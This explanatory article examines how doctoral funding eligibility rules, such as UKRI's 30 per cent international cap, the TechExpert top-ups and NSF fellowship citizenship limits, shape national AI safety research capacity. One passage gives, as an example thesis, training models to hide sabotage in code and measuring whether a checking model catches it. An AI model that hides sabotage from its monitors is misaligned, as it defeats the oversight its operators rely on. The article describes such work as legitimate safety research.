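# How doctoral funding eligibility rules shape national capacity for AI safety research

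## How a doctorate is funded and how it adds to a country's AI safety research

Doctoral funding eligibility rules determine who may hold a paid PhD place. Governments, research funders and universities set these rules, usually based on an applicant's citizenship, immigration status or place of residence. A PhD takes several years of full-time research, and few people can pay for that themselves, so in practice the rules also determine who gets trained. Applicants from abroad must also meet visa rules, which require permission to enter the country and, later, separate permission to stay and work there.

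Eligibility rules for doctoral funding matter to a country that wants more people working on AI safety, meaning research to make AI systems behave as intended and to find and prevent serious harm from them. A doctorate is one of the main ways into that work. A government that reserves its PhD places for its own residents may end up with more safety researchers, because the people it trains are more likely to stay. It may instead end up with fewer, because it has turned away good applicants and left places empty. The outcome depends on several steps between the decision to fund a place and the graduate starting work as a researcher.

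### What a PhD place costs

The university charges a tuition fee, and the student needs a living allowance, called a stipend. The project needs equipment, travel and, in machine learning, computing time. It also needs the supervisor's hours, technicians and administrators, and the building they all work in.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is Britain's main public funder of research and doctoral training. Its *Guidance for training grant holders* gives a minimum annual stipend of £21,805 and an annual fee level of £5,238 for 2026-27. At those rates, a four-year PhD costs about £108,000, excluding equipment.

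The fee covers only a small part of what the university spends. For UKRI's *Understanding the full economic costs of doctoral training* (2024), the consultancy Pye Tait interviewed staff at 40 universities, who named supervisors' time as the largest cost. One interviewee put the stipend and fees for a three-year PhD at about £75,000. Consumables and equipment took the total past £100,000, and a full share of staff time, buildings and central services brought it to between £130,000 and £140,000. National figures are similar. The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026) reports that universities in England and Northern Ireland spent £3,151 million on training and supervising the equivalent of 79,291 full-time research students, or roughly £39,700 per student per year. Their income for this work covered 44.2 per cent of the cost.

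Universities draw the rest from several sources. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2025) lists sources of support for doctoral training, including block grants, industry, charities, self-funded students and the surplus that universities make on international students' tuition fees. An extra funded place therefore requires money from the university as well as the funder. A department can also run out of supervisors while it still has stipends to offer.

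### Four ways to pay for it

British doctorates are usually funded through a studentship, a place that comes with fees paid and a stipend. UKRI awards a training grant to a university rather than paying students directly, and the university advertises the places, checks eligibility and chooses the students. Unless the grant's conditions differ, UKRI must fund at least half the cost of each studentship, and the university or an outside partner covers the rest. Many studentships are in a centre for doctoral training (CDT), a UKRI-funded programme that trains yearly cohorts of PhD students in one field. Some studentships have a set project, while in others the student chooses a topic after arriving.

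With a fellowship, the funder chooses the student, who can usually choose their own supervisor and topic. For example, fellows in the US National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship may pursue their own research ideas and can move to another university after the first year. The fellowship provides three years of support, usable over five years. Each funded year, the student gets a $37,000 stipend and the university gets $16,000 in place of tuition and fees, so a full award is worth $159,000. NSF expects to make about 1,500 awards in its competition for the 2027 fiscal year.

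In a research assistantship, a professor wins a grant for a project and hires a student to work on it, which ties the student to that project. This is the most common way to fund a computer science doctorate in the United States. Whether a foreign student can hold an assistantship depends on the terms of the grant and the student's visa, but professors can often hire from any country.

In much of continental Europe, universities employ their doctoral researchers, who have a contract, a salary and social insurance. Applicants compete for these posts much as they would for any other job.

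How much a doctorate adds to AI safety research depends heavily on who picks the topic. A fellow who wants to work on safety needs only a willing supervisor, while a research assistant needs a professor who already has a safety grant. A funder could therefore pay for hundreds of extra computing PhDs and get very little safety research if the professors' grants are for something else.

### What "eligible" means

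People often call restricted places "nationality-restricted", but the term is usually imprecise. Citizenship refers to which passport a person holds. Immigration status is the permission under which someone lives in a country, such as a student visa or a right to remain permanently. Residence is where someone has been living and for how long. Fee status determines which tuition fee a university charges, and in Britain it depends on both immigration status and residence.

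To get the lower domestic fee in England, a student needs home fee status. According to the House of Commons Library, this generally means being "settled" (living in the UK with no time limit on the stay) and having been ordinarily resident there for the three years before the course. The University of Reading's *Home or international* adds that the main reason for living in the UK must not have been full-time education. There are exceptions, including one for an adult without British nationality who has spent half their life in the country.

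Citizenship alone does not determine who counts as a home student. An Indian citizen with indefinite leave to remain who has worked in Leeds for six years is a home student. A British citizen who grew up in Dubai may not be, unless the university accepts that the absence was temporary. A Brazilian who came to London at eighteen on a student visa and has just finished a degree there is not a home student, despite having lived there for years.

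The American fellowship comes closer to a nationality rule, but NSF accepts permanent residents as well as US citizens and nationals. A Chinese citizen can therefore apply with a green card but not with a student visa. In the UK, "international student" means a student without home fee status, while in US statistics it means a student on a temporary visa.

Eligibility rules also differ in strictness. NSF's condition excludes everyone who fails it, while UKRI lets universities give some studentships to international students. The cap varies between its research councils but is usually 30 per cent of each cohort. An eligible applicant may still be unable to afford to come, because UKRI will not pay the difference between a university's home fee and a higher international fee. The university may waive that difference, find another payer or charge the student.

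### What a safety doctorate contributes

Much AI safety research is experimental computer science. For example, a company that uses one AI model to check code written by another might want to know how often the checker would miss deliberate sabotage. To study this for a thesis, a doctoral student could build a set of coding tasks, train models to hide faults in their answers, measure how many faults the checker catches, and then try to raise that number without overwhelming human reviewers with false alarms.

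Interpretability is the part of AI safety research that studies what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. A student might ask whether a language model has some internal signal when it makes a false statement despite having the information needed to identify it as false. The student would record the model's internal activity on true and false statements, look for a pattern that separates them, alter that pattern to see whether the answers change, and check whether the method works on a different model.

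AI safety research needs people with the right skills, experienced supervisors, computing power, access to capable models and, eventually, jobs. A doctorate provides several years of one person's time and trains that person to run a research project independently. It also gives them published work to show an employer. It does not by itself provide a large computing budget or access to AI companies' unreleased models, and it is slow, since a student who starts a four-year PhD in autumn 2027 finishes in 2031. Some people enter the field without a doctorate, from software engineering or through short research fellowships, so a count of doctorates misses them.

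### From applicant to national capacity

National capacity is the number and skill of people working in a country who can do a given kind of research. Building it takes several steps, starting with funded doctoral places. UKRI supported 5,115 of the 29,445 students who began doctorates in the UK in 2024-25, or 17 per cent. More money does not always buy more places. Between the financial years 2015-16 and 2024-25, UKRI's yearly spending on studentships rose by 32 per cent, while the number of new students fell by 22 per cent. Over that period, stipends rose sharply and partner organisations' contributions to the CDTs fell from their peak. In the final year, 23 of 65 new centres had not yet taken their first students.

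Eligibility rules then determine who may apply for the places, and visa officers decide which of the selected foreign students may accept them. Only a minority of students choose a safety topic, and some students drop out. After graduating, some leave the country. Foreign graduates who want to stay need permission to work, which in the United States usually means Optional Practical Training (a limited period of work on a student visa) and then the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. People who trained elsewhere also move to the country and add to the total.

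A hypothetical cohort of 100 places, 70 for home students and 30 for international students, shows how the losses build up. The rates below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Step | Assumption | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Funded places | The funder pays for 100 | 100 |
| Who may apply | Suitable applicants take 66 home places and all 30 international places | 96 |
| Who gets a visa | 24 of the 30 international students do | 90 |
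| Who chooses a safety topic | One student in three | 30 |
| Who finishes | Four in five | 24 |
| Who stays | Three in four | 18 |
| Arrivals from abroad | Four trained researchers move in | 22 |

One hundred funded places yield 18 safety researchers, although no single step after the choice of topic causes a very large loss. The shares of students who remain after each step multiply, so improving a step helps more if that step was losing more students. If every international student got a visa, the total would rise from 18 to about 19. If half the students chose safety topics instead of a third, it would rise to 27. Ten more funded places would add fewer than two researchers if the shares stayed the same.

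The same arithmetic can be applied to closing the 30 international places to foreigners. In the example, 24 students start in those places. Closing them to foreigners would gain the country researchers if home applicants of the same quality filled more than 24 of the places, and lose it researchers if they filled fewer. The result therefore depends largely on crowding out, which happens when a domestic student loses a place because an international student takes it. The threshold also depends on the stay rate, which is the share of a group of graduates still living or working in the country of their PhD after a given number of years. If 80 per cent of home graduates stayed and 60 per cent of international graduates did, 18 extra home students would be enough to match the 24 from abroad.

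The calculation treats all researchers as equally good, although one exceptional supervisor may matter more than several average graduates. It does not account for people who stay in the country but leave safety for other work. It also counts every emigrant as a loss, which is right for national capacity but not for global capacity, since researchers who move abroad can still publish results that everyone can use.

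### How anyone could know

Official rules and administrative records show who may apply, how many places exist and how many visas a government issues. They can show that a number fell after a rule changed, but not that the rule caused the fall. Applicants may have lost interest, or funders may have cut places in the same year.

Economists can predict the effect of an eligibility restriction from assumptions about how many suitable applicants there are and whether the number of places is fixed. This shows which facts matter, but the prediction is only as reliable as the assumptions.

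To separate cause from coincidence, researchers look for natural experiments, which are outside events or rule changes that affect some people and not others. For example, if a government suddenly bars foreign students from engineering studentships but not chemistry ones, and domestic enrolment then rises in engineering and stays flat in chemistry, the ban is a plausible cause. Natural experiments are the best evidence available on what a rule does, though the event may have happened decades ago or in a field with a very different job market.

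Tracking studies follow graduates after the degree to measure stay rates, the share who remain in the country. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University assembled career histories for 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities and analysed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals. Such data can show where people went but not where they would have gone under other visa rules, and graduates' choices from several years ago may be a poor guide to choices now. Researchers can also survey graduates about why they left, but people do not always do what they say they intend to do, and those who reply may differ from those who don't.

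The only direct evidence about the AI safety field comes from the records of its doctoral programmes and fellowships. The numbers are small, and the programmes select people who already want to do safety work, so some of their graduates would have entered the field anyway. Nearly all the larger studies cover science PhDs, or AI PhDs in general, and how well their findings apply to safety will vary between stages of a researcher's path. Writing a thesis on safety rather than computer vision probably has little effect on whether a student gets a visa, but it may greatly affect whether they stay after graduating. An AI graduate can find work in almost any rich country, while a safety specialist may find only a handful of employers in most of them.

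## Who can hold a publicly funded studentship in the United Kingdom

Before the 2021-22 academic year, UKRI reserved full studentships for people who met a UK residence test. Students from the European Union who did not meet it could get a "fees-only" award, which covered tuition but not living costs. Most students from elsewhere could get neither.

Britain's departure from the EU forced UKRI to reconsider who could hold its studentships, because EU students arriving from August 2021 would count as international. UKRI opened them to students from any country, under rules set out in *Changes to EU and International Eligibility for UKRI funded studentships* (UKRI, 2020). Anyone who wins a studentship now gets a stipend and a fee payment at the home rate, and fees-only awards have ended. UKRI also capped international students, normally at 30 per cent of each intake. It said it had opened the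 studentships because international students contribute "skills, ideas and networks", according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI opens postgraduate funding up to international students* (2020).

After the change, EU applicants could win funding for a stipend as well as fees, but they had to compete with applicants from the rest of the world for a limited share of the places.

### How the 30 per cent cap works

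A university applies the cap on international students separately to each training grant and each year's intake. It takes 30 per cent of the students UKRI funds in that intake and rounds to the nearest whole number. An intake of ten or 11 can include three international students, and an intake of 12 can include four, which is a third of the total. Research councils may set a higher or lower limit for particular schemes, for example where student numbers are very low. Universities cannot set their own cap or restrict eligibility.

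UKRI classifies a student as home or international based on their status on the first day of the studentship, and this classification stays the same for the whole award. An international student who gains permanent residence in their second year is still international for UKRI's purposes.

The cap covers only students whom UKRI funds. Students funded by a company or the university do not count towards it, so a centre with generous partners can recruit more international students. The Quantum Informatics CDT, which the University of Edinburgh leads, admits about 16 students a year. No more than 30 per cent of those funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's councils, can be international. With partner-funded places included, the centre aims for closer to 40 per cent of the whole cohort, or around six students, according to its *Frequently Asked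 Questions*. For example, if EPSRC funded 11 of the 16, three of those could be international and partners could pay for three more.

How the cap applies to students with mixed funding is less clear. UKRI (2025) confirmed that EPSRC is letting the centres from its 2023 competition try studentships for which it pays between 1 and 49 per cent of the cost, below the usual minimum of half. In its annual survey of the AI centres, UKRI asks how many home and international students are funded "fully or partly" by the grant. That suggests the cap covers students who receive even a small UKRI contribution.

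The cap's effect depends on the mix of home and international applicants. At the CDT in Compound Semiconductor Manufacturing, led by Cardiff University, about 75 per cent of applicants are international. If 100 people with that mix applied for ten places, the 75 international applicants would compete for three places and the 25 home applicants for seven, so their success rates would be 4 per cent and 28 per cent. Some of the international applicants may not have met the entry requirements, so the gap between equally good candidates could be smaller. A centre for AI safety may also attract a different mix. But where the share of international applicants is that high, a centre will have to reject some who are stronger than the last home student it admits.

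### Who pays the difference in fees

UKRI's fee payment, £5,238 in 2026-27, is far below what universities charge international students. The University of Warwick's *PGR Stipend & Fee Rates* lists two fee bands for overseas research students that year, £25,290 and £33,110.

A centre might admit ten students a year, three of them international, and charge Warwick's fees. If the university covered the difference itself and the rates stayed flat for four years, one intake would cost it the following:

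| | Lower fee band | Higher fee band |
|---|---|---|
| International fee per year | £25,290 | £33,110 |
| UKRI's payment per year | £5,238 | £5,238 |
| Gap per student per year | £20,052 | £27,872 |
| Gap per student over four years | £80,208 | £111,488 |
| Gap for three students over four years | £240,624 | £334,464 |

Fees usually rise from year to year. At Warwick's projected fees for the following three years, the totals for three students rise to about £263,000 and £356,000. International research students at the University of Edinburgh instead pay a fixed annual fee for the whole degree, according to the university's *Fees for research degrees 2026-2027*.

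These sums are for a single intake. From its fourth year, the centre would have 12 international students enrolled at once, and the university would have to cover £240,624 a year in the lower band or £334,464 in the higher one. UKRI asked for five intakes of at least ten students in its call for the current AI centres. Over five intakes, the gap comes to £1.2 million in the lower band and £1.7 million in the higher one if rates stay flat.

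The university could charge students the gap, but only the few with savings or a second scholarship could pay it. In the lower band, a student on the minimum stipend of £21,805 who paid the whole gap would have £1,753 a year left to live on. In the higher band, the gap is about £6,000 more than the stipend.

If the student would not otherwise have come, a waiver costs the university less than the table indicates, because the university gives up a fee it would never have received. But it still has to bear most of the cost of supervising the student.

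### Why the real limit can be lower than 30 per cent

UKRI tells universities that they must not let financial considerations affect their choice between candidates. A university can still decide beforehand how many fee waivers it will pay for, which may be fewer than the cap allows. The University of Cambridge's Sensor CDT opens up to 30 per cent of its EPSRC studentships to overseas applicants, but they need a university bursary to cover the extra fees. Two students in its 2022 intake received such a bursary.

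Edinburgh pays the difference between home and international fees for every international student in its CDT in Machine Learning Systems. The centre takes at most three international students in an intake of about 12, or 25 per cent. UKRI's rounding rule would allow a fourth if UKRI funded all 12 students.

Students also face costs that the studentship does not cover. The Quantum Informatics CDT puts the student visa at £558 and the health surcharge at £4,268, which the student must pay in full when applying for the visa. Together they come to more than a fifth of a year's stipend, and students must pay them before they receive their first stipend payment. Some good applicants may turn down a funded place for that reason alone.

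Centres sometimes reserve particular places for home students. The University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) limited a law studentship at SAINTS, York's centre for doctoral training in safe AI, to applicants with home fee status. In 2024 the Safe and Trusted AI CDT accepted applicants from any country for all its projects except one. Cambridge's Sensor CDT reopened applications for October 2026 to home students only (*Applications for fully funded studentships have reopened*). A late round like this probably means the centre had filled its international places and still had money for home students. If so, the cap kept a funded place open that an international applicant could have taken, though a home applicant may have filled it later.

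One centre has a true nationality rule. CDT SPADS, which Edinburgh runs with Heriot-Watt University to train students in sensing and AI for defence, rejects anyone who needs a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, a government security check on foreigners who want to study sensitive technology. Its *How to apply* allows no exceptions. Whether applicants need a certificate depends on their nationality, so a Canadian can apply for one of the few international places, but an Indian citizen who needs a visa cannot.

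### Programmes that take only home students

The University of Nottingham's AI Doctoral Training Centre reserves all its fully funded studentships for home students, according to its *AI DTC Studentship Application Guide*. Students who started in October 2026 get 42 months of funding at UKRI's stipend rate.

This is hard to reconcile with UKRI's instruction that universities may not restrict eligibility. The guide refers to EPSRC as the funding body, while the University of Nottingham's *PhD studentship multidisciplinary research in artificial intelligence* describes the centre as an initiative of the university. If the university is paying from its own funds, UKRI's rule does not apply. If the money comes from a larger EPSRC grant, Nottingham could reserve this programme for home students and stay within the cap across the whole grant, because the cap sets no minimum, but it would still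 be restricting eligibility for the AI centre's places.

According to the University of Nottingham's *Doctoral Training Programmes*, UKRI-funded programmes elsewhere in the university are open to international applicants and can offer money towards the difference between home and international fees. An applicant from abroad can therefore be eligible for a studentship in one Nottingham department but not in another, and has to check each programme separately.

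### TechExpert

Since 2026 the government has also used a scheme called TechExpert, part of its TechFirst technology skills programme, to pay some home students more than international students in the same centre. According to GOV.UK's *TechExpert* (2025), 500 home doctoral students would receive up to £10,000 a year on top of their stipend. The page listed 39 participating centres and similar grants, chosen for their fit with the government's Industrial Strategy. Their subjects range from quantum computing to plant biology, and nine are UKRI AI centres.

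In July 2026 the government expanded the scheme to 1,000 home students over two intakes and renamed it TechFirst PhD Support. GOV.UK now states that international students are not eligible.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds the scheme, which EPSRC runs with two other research councils. CDT SPADS's *TechExpert* (2025) gives the original budget as £48.4 million. Paying 500 students £10,000 a year for four years would cost £20 million, and paying 1,000 would cost £40 million, so the original budget might also cover the second intake.

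For 2026 entry, the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence* offered £31,000 a year to students with home fee status and £21,000 to everyone else. UKRI later set the year's minimum stipend, which every UKRI-funded student must receive, at £21,805. The Cambridge sensor centre and the Quantum Informatics CDT both add the full £10,000 to that minimum for home students, bringing their stipend to £31,805. If York has done the same, its home students receive 46 per cent more than its international students, or £40,000 more over four years.

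The gap may be narrower for students who start in 2027. SPADS is advertising £30,000 for home students, while its international rate for 2026-27 was £24,245. The University of Bristol's *Funding* also lists £30,000 for home students. International students there get UKRI's minimum plus £3,385, or £25,190 at the 2026-27 rate. The gap is therefore about £5,800 at SPADS and £4,800 at Bristol, partly because both centres pay international students more than the minimum. At a centre that paid only the minimum, it would be around £8,000.

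TechExpert raises the pay of students in existing doctoral places and does not create new ones. At UKRI's minimum rates, the £20 million for the first 500 students would have paid the stipends and home fees of about 185 more students for four years. However, higher pay may be the better use of the money if a centre cannot find suitable people to fill extra places. UKRI already encouraged universities to use their training grants flexibly, for example to offer larger stipends in fields where they struggled to recruit, but universities must cover any spending beyond the value of the grant.

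The scheme is a pilot, and SPADS describes it as a test of whether a higher stipend makes a doctorate a realistic alternative to an entry-level job in industry. The first students on the higher rate started only in autumn 2026, so nobody yet knows whether they finish more often or stay in research. The results will be hard to interpret because the government chose the centres for their subjects, which means they already differed from the others. A rise in home applications could also reflect growing interest in AI or a weak market for graduate jobs.

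Very little of the money goes to AI safety. York's SAINTS CDT admits about 12 students a year, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. If four of them were international, eight would receive the top-up, fewer than 2 per cent of the first 500. Students at other centres on the list may also choose safety topics, particularly at Edinburgh's centre for responsible and trustworthy language technology. The SAINTS CDT announced that it planned to open its competition for 2027-28 in November or December 2026.

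### The government's reasons and the centres' misgivings

The government says it focuses the money on home students to strengthen the domestic supply of talent in priority technologies. SPADS tells applicants that UKRI, EPSRC and DSIT set the condition to increase national capability in technology for defence and security. York's advertisement refers to national capability in AI safety.

This reasoning assumes that capable home graduates are passing up doctorates because industry pays better, which the pilot may help to establish. It also assumes that home students are more likely than international ones to use their training in Britain afterwards. That depends on stay rates, and the size of the difference matters as well as its direction. There was also some public concern about domestic students losing out. British starters on UKRI funding fell by 29 per cent between 2018-19 and 2021-22,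 according to EdCentral's *Domestic students squeezed out as UKRI PhD support contracts*, although UKRI was supporting fewer new students overall.

The government recruits AI researchers from abroad once they are established. DSIT's *TechFirst* (2025) describes the Turing AI Global Fellowships, which bring them to Britain for five years and help with visas, relocation and moving their families. The same programme therefore pays to attract senior foreign researchers but leaves foreign doctoral students out of its stipend increase. This makes some sense because a senior researcher can start supervising students almost at once. But a foreign doctoral student who stays in Britain could become a senior researcher whom the country would not need to recruit from abroad.

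SPADS tells applicants that the difference in pay is a "difficult situation" for international students, who already have higher costs, and that these students are very important to the centre. It cannot afford to raise their stipends itself. All its students win their places on merit and get the same training. TechExpert students must do up to ten extra days of activities a year, such as outreach in support of technology careers, but this hardly explains the £10,000 difference.

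A centre could lose its best international applicants. A strong candidate in machine learning can usually compare offers from several countries, and may see a stipend lower than their classmates' as a sign that they are less welcome. But TechExpert does not reduce what international students receive, so those who would have accepted £21,805 before the scheme may well still accept it.

### UKRI's AI budget

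Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reports that UKRI's budget for AI research will rise from £143 million in 2026-27 to £397 million in 2029-30. Across all its activities, UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, its largest investment in any single area. Part of that is for work UKRI will do on DSIT's behalf, and the government's announcement, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, says this part may change.

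UKRI now divides its spending into four categories, or "buckets". The £397 million for AI research is in the bucket for government and societal priorities, while PhD funding is in a separate one, along with infrastructure and research institutes. UKRI could therefore nearly triple its AI research budget without adding any AI studentships.

Some growth in doctoral training is still likely. In its AI strategy, UKRI promises to expand doctoral and fellowship routes that it will design with businesses, according to UKTN's *UKRI launches its first-ever AI strategy* (2026). UKRI is also putting £60 million into new AI research laboratories. SES, a consortium of universities involved in two of them, expects the investment to create opportunities for PhD students (*£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*). By comparison, UKRI's call for the current AI centres offered up to £117 million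 for 10 to 15 centres with at least 50 students each, or at least 500 students in total.

It is uncertain how much of the new money will reach safety research. UKRI's strategy names explainable AI, which overlaps with interpretability, and lists responsible and trustworthy AI among its six priorities. Both labels also cover work that most safety researchers would not count as safety research, such as explaining a credit decision to a customer. If business partners help design the programmes, they may prefer such applied topics.

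New studentships would normally come under the 30 per cent cap too, and universities would still have to cover the fee gap. UKRI's councils can set a different cap for strategic reasons, so a council that wanted more international students in AI safety could raise the limit for a single scheme without changing the national rule. It would also need someone other than UKRI to pay the extra fees.

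## Who can hold doctoral funding in the United States and other countries

The US government funds doctorates mainly through fellowships and research assistantships. Federal fellowships are limited to US citizens, nationals and, in most cases, permanent residents. Research assistantships, which professors pay for from federal grants, are generally open to students on visas too. The government has no equivalent of UKRI's 30 per cent cap on international students.

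Several US agencies restrict fellowships and training grants by citizenship or residency. Like NSF, the Department of Energy limits its computational science fellowship to citizens and permanent residents. The Department of Defense is stricter and excludes permanent residents from its main graduate fellowship. The National Institutes of Health gives universities training grants to support groups of students, but only citizens, nationals and permanent residents can receive stipends from them. Ordinary NSF research grants have no such general condition, so a professor can hire the best applicant from any country. The main exceptions are projects that involve classified work or export-controlled technology, which are more common in defence research.

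### How a professor's grant steers the student's topic

International students depend more on professors' grants because most federal fellowships are closed to them. In NSF's annual survey of new doctorate holders, graduates on temporary visas are more likely than citizens to report an assistantship as their main support. Part of the gap exists because many of them study engineering or computing, where assistantships are common for everyone.

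Suppose two students in the same department want to work on detecting sabotage in AI-written code. One is American and wins an NSF fellowship, so she only has to find a willing supervisor. The other is on a student visa and joins a professor whose grant is for finding tumours in medical scans. He will probably write his thesis on scans. He might be able to study why the scanning model makes mistakes and so learn some interpretability methods, but the professor still has to show the funder results on tumours.

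Some grants allow a wider range of topics. A grant for trustworthy machine learning, for example, could cover almost any interpretability project. A professor with a safety grant can also fund students of any nationality, so an American funder that wants more safety research can reach more students through grants to professors than through federal fellowships.

NSF partly determines the subjects of those grants. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, the agency's acting head, Stone (2026), says it plans to balance projects that scientists propose with calls in which NSF sets the goal. If more of the money goes to goals that NSF sets, those goals will shape more international students' theses. NSF will also let more researchers request grants of five years or longer, an option it included in more than $1.5 billion of funding calls in August 2026. Longer grants could help doctoral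 students, who often have to change projects because a three-year grant ends before they finish.

International students can also fund a doctorate through a teaching assistantship, which leaves the thesis topic open but takes up many hours a week. Some fellowships from universities and private donors have no nationality rule.

Fellowships reserved for Americans can also help international students indirectly. If a professor's grant pays for two students and one of them wins a fellowship, the grant can pay for a third student from any country. The number of these fellowships is therefore a poor guide to how many international students a department trains.

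### Who can hold the NSF fellowship

Applicants for the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship must meet its nationality condition by the application deadline and again when they accept the award. Having applied for citizenship is not enough. NSF ties this condition to its goal of developing "a robust domestic STEM workforce" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

The limits on previous study also exclude many Americans. Final-year undergraduates and people with a bachelor's degree who have never started a graduate degree can apply. Graduate students can apply only once, in the first year of their first graduate programme. An American who takes a master's degree in machine learning, works for two years and then decides to do a doctorate on AI safety is ineligible. So is a second-year doctoral student who wants to switch to safety from another topic. This rule may matter more in AI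 safety than in chemistry, because AI safety is a young field that people often discover late.

NSF fellows must study full time at an accredited non-profit institution with a campus in the United States. The university must cover any tuition above the $16,000 a year that NSF pays, much as a British university may have to cover the difference between home and international fees. Fellows have no duty to work in the United States afterwards, so NSF relies on choosing people who are likely to stay.

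The fellowship pays for three years, while an American doctorate in computing usually takes five or six. Most fellows therefore need an assistantship for the rest, and their choice of topic can narrow when the fellowship runs out.

### Fewer awards in 2027

Zhang (2026), in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*, reports that the number of awards dropped sharply in 2025 and then reached a record of nearly 2,600 in 2026. NSF's own figure for 2026 is 2,500 awards from nearly 14,000 applicants, plus 1,470 honourable mentions. The agency expects to make 1,500 awards in 2027, depending on its budget.

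About 18 per cent of applicants won a fellowship in 2026. If the same number apply for 1,500 awards, the rate will fall to about 11 per cent. A full award is worth $159,000, so 1,000 fewer fellowships means about $159 million less for students and their universities over the life of the awards.

The plans could change again. The White House asked for deep cuts to the programme in its budget requests for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 but, as Zhang notes, proposed expanding it in July 2026. An undergraduate deciding whether to apply for a doctorate cannot plan around numbers that change this much from year to year.

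AI may lose fewer awards than other subjects. NSF says it will emphasise the government's priorities, and applicants can now choose artificial intelligence as a subfield in all ten of the fellowship's major fields, from geosciences to psychology. Still, a subject that received a tenth of the awards in 2026 would need a sixth of them in 2027 to keep the same number.

There is no subfield for AI safety. Someone proposing an interpretability thesis would probably apply under artificial intelligence or machine learning and compete with every other kind of AI project. The reviewers might be experts in robotics or speech recognition, so the applicant would have to explain why the safety question matters as well as how they would answer it.

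### What the removal of social sciences means for AI governance

Research on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that control how people build and use AI, has lost much of its access to the fellowship. The American Political Science Association (APSA, 2026) counted eight social science subfields that NSF removed for the new competition: political science, public policy, international relations, science policy, the social-scientific study of law, cultural anthropology, communications, and education in the social sciences.

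NSF also dropped its major field for research on STEM education. APSA and the organisations that signed its statement complained that NSF gave no reason for the changes and asked it to restore the subjects.

Students would normally study AI governance in several of the removed subjects. A thesis on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty belongs in international relations, and one on whether a state's AI law changed company behaviour belongs in public policy or political science.

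Some of this work could still qualify under another heading. Economics, sociology, science and technology studies, and decision making and risk analysis remain on the list, which also includes artificial intelligence as a subfield of the social sciences. But fellows must enrol in the degree programme that best matches their proposal. A student could probably study AI regulation in a sociology department, but would struggle to show that a political science programme was eligible. NSF may return applications in ineligible fields without review.

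The fellowship's rules also exclude research that aims to influence or bring about a particular policy, although they allow research that informs STEM policy. A student could propose to measure how often AI companies report serious incidents under different laws, but not to win support for mandatory licensing. Much governance research is harder to classify because papers often end with recommendations, so cautious applicants may leave out questions of practical use to governments.

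American computer science students who don't get a fellowship can usually look for an assistantship. Political science has far fewer large grants that pay for doctoral students, so governance students are more likely to depend on university money and teaching. Losing access to the fellowship could therefore hurt them more, even though few of them would have won one.

### New programmes for American students

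According to Stone, NSF's talent programmes are becoming a separate portfolio aimed at the domestic STEM workforce. In October 2026 NSF promised further investment in "exceptional students and early-career researchers", under a headline about support for American talent. NSF's research grants remain the main source of federal funding for everyone else.

On 3 December 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited universities to propose combined degrees under a pilot programme, *Accelerated Bachelor's to PhD (AccelPhD)*. Students would earn a bachelor's degree and a doctorate in six years instead of the usual nine or more. The programme covers a stipend, education costs and professional training for students in fields that support American leadership in strategic technologies. The first proposals are due in March 2027, so even students who start that autumn would not finish until 2033.

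In its synopsis of the programme, NSF sets no citizenship requirement for students and does not oblige them to work in the United States afterwards. Its existing traineeships pay stipends only to citizens, nationals and permanent residents, and a similar limit would fit the aim of the new portfolio. The main demand on students is that they choose a doctorate as undergraduates, possibly before they have encountered AI safety as a research subject. The six-year timetable also leaves little room to change direction.

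A second pilot shortens the doctorate to four years and adds research placements in industry. NSF is providing $47 million over five years for more than 250 students, and companies and nearly three dozen universities are contributing more (NSF, 2026). NSF notes that more than 65 per cent of new doctorate holders in engineering, physical sciences and computing who have a definite job are going into industry. For a safety student, a placement at an AI company could provide access to models and computing power that a university lacks. It could also tie the thesis to the company's commercial interests.

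The *PHD Talent Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Mark Warner, would add another route to doctoral funding by having the Department of Energy support accelerated doctorates through partnerships between universities, national laboratories and industry. Its stated purpose is to strengthen the domestic science and engineering workforce.

One American scheme, CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service, does require students to work in return for their funding. NSF has made the first awards under the scheme, which extends an older cybersecurity programme to AI. The older programme was open only to citizens and permanent residents, who had to work in government after graduating, usually for as long as they had held the scholarship. This kind of requirement can bring technical staff into public agencies that cannot match company salaries, but it may put off students who do not want to commit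 to a job in advance.

### Doctoral posts as jobs in Germany and the Netherlands

In Germany, many doctoral researchers are employees of a university or research institute. They are usually paid on the public sector's pay grade for graduates, which starts at more than €4,600 a month before tax for full-time work. Many contracts are part-time, although full-time ones are common in computer science. German law lets universities employ researchers on fixed-term contracts for up to six years before they complete a doctorate.

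Dutch universities also hire most of their doctoral researchers, normally for four years full-time. Pay starts at about €3,000 a month and rises each year to nearly €3,900 under the national agreement for universities.

Neither country generally reserves these posts for its own citizens. A researcher from outside the EU needs a residence permit, but the employer pays them about the same salary as a local researcher. Employed doctoral researchers do not pay international tuition fees, so a Dutch professor can choose an Indian applicant without having to cover higher fees. A British professor who makes the same choice may need a fee waiver worth £80,000 or more.

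Paying doctoral researchers a full salary with social insurance makes each place expensive, so a fixed budget funds fewer of them. The employer also has more control over the topic. Universities often advertise a post for a particular project, and the successful applicant shapes the details. In Germany, a post funded from a professor's core budget can leave the topic more open but usually includes teaching. Someone who wants to do interpretability research needs a group that is already hiring for it or a professor willing to broaden a project to include it.

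### Capped awards in Canada and Australia

Canada's main federal doctoral scholarship pays C$40,000 a year for three years, and students propose their own research. Citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee protection can apply. When the government merged its separate doctoral awards in 2025, it also let foreign students at Canadian universities compete for a limited share of the awards. Professors can use their grants to pay students of any nationality, as in the United States.

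In December 2025 the Canadian government announced C$133.6 million over three years to help doctoral students and early-career researchers move to Canada. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is emphasising domestic students, so some applicants may find it easier to move to Canada than to the United States.

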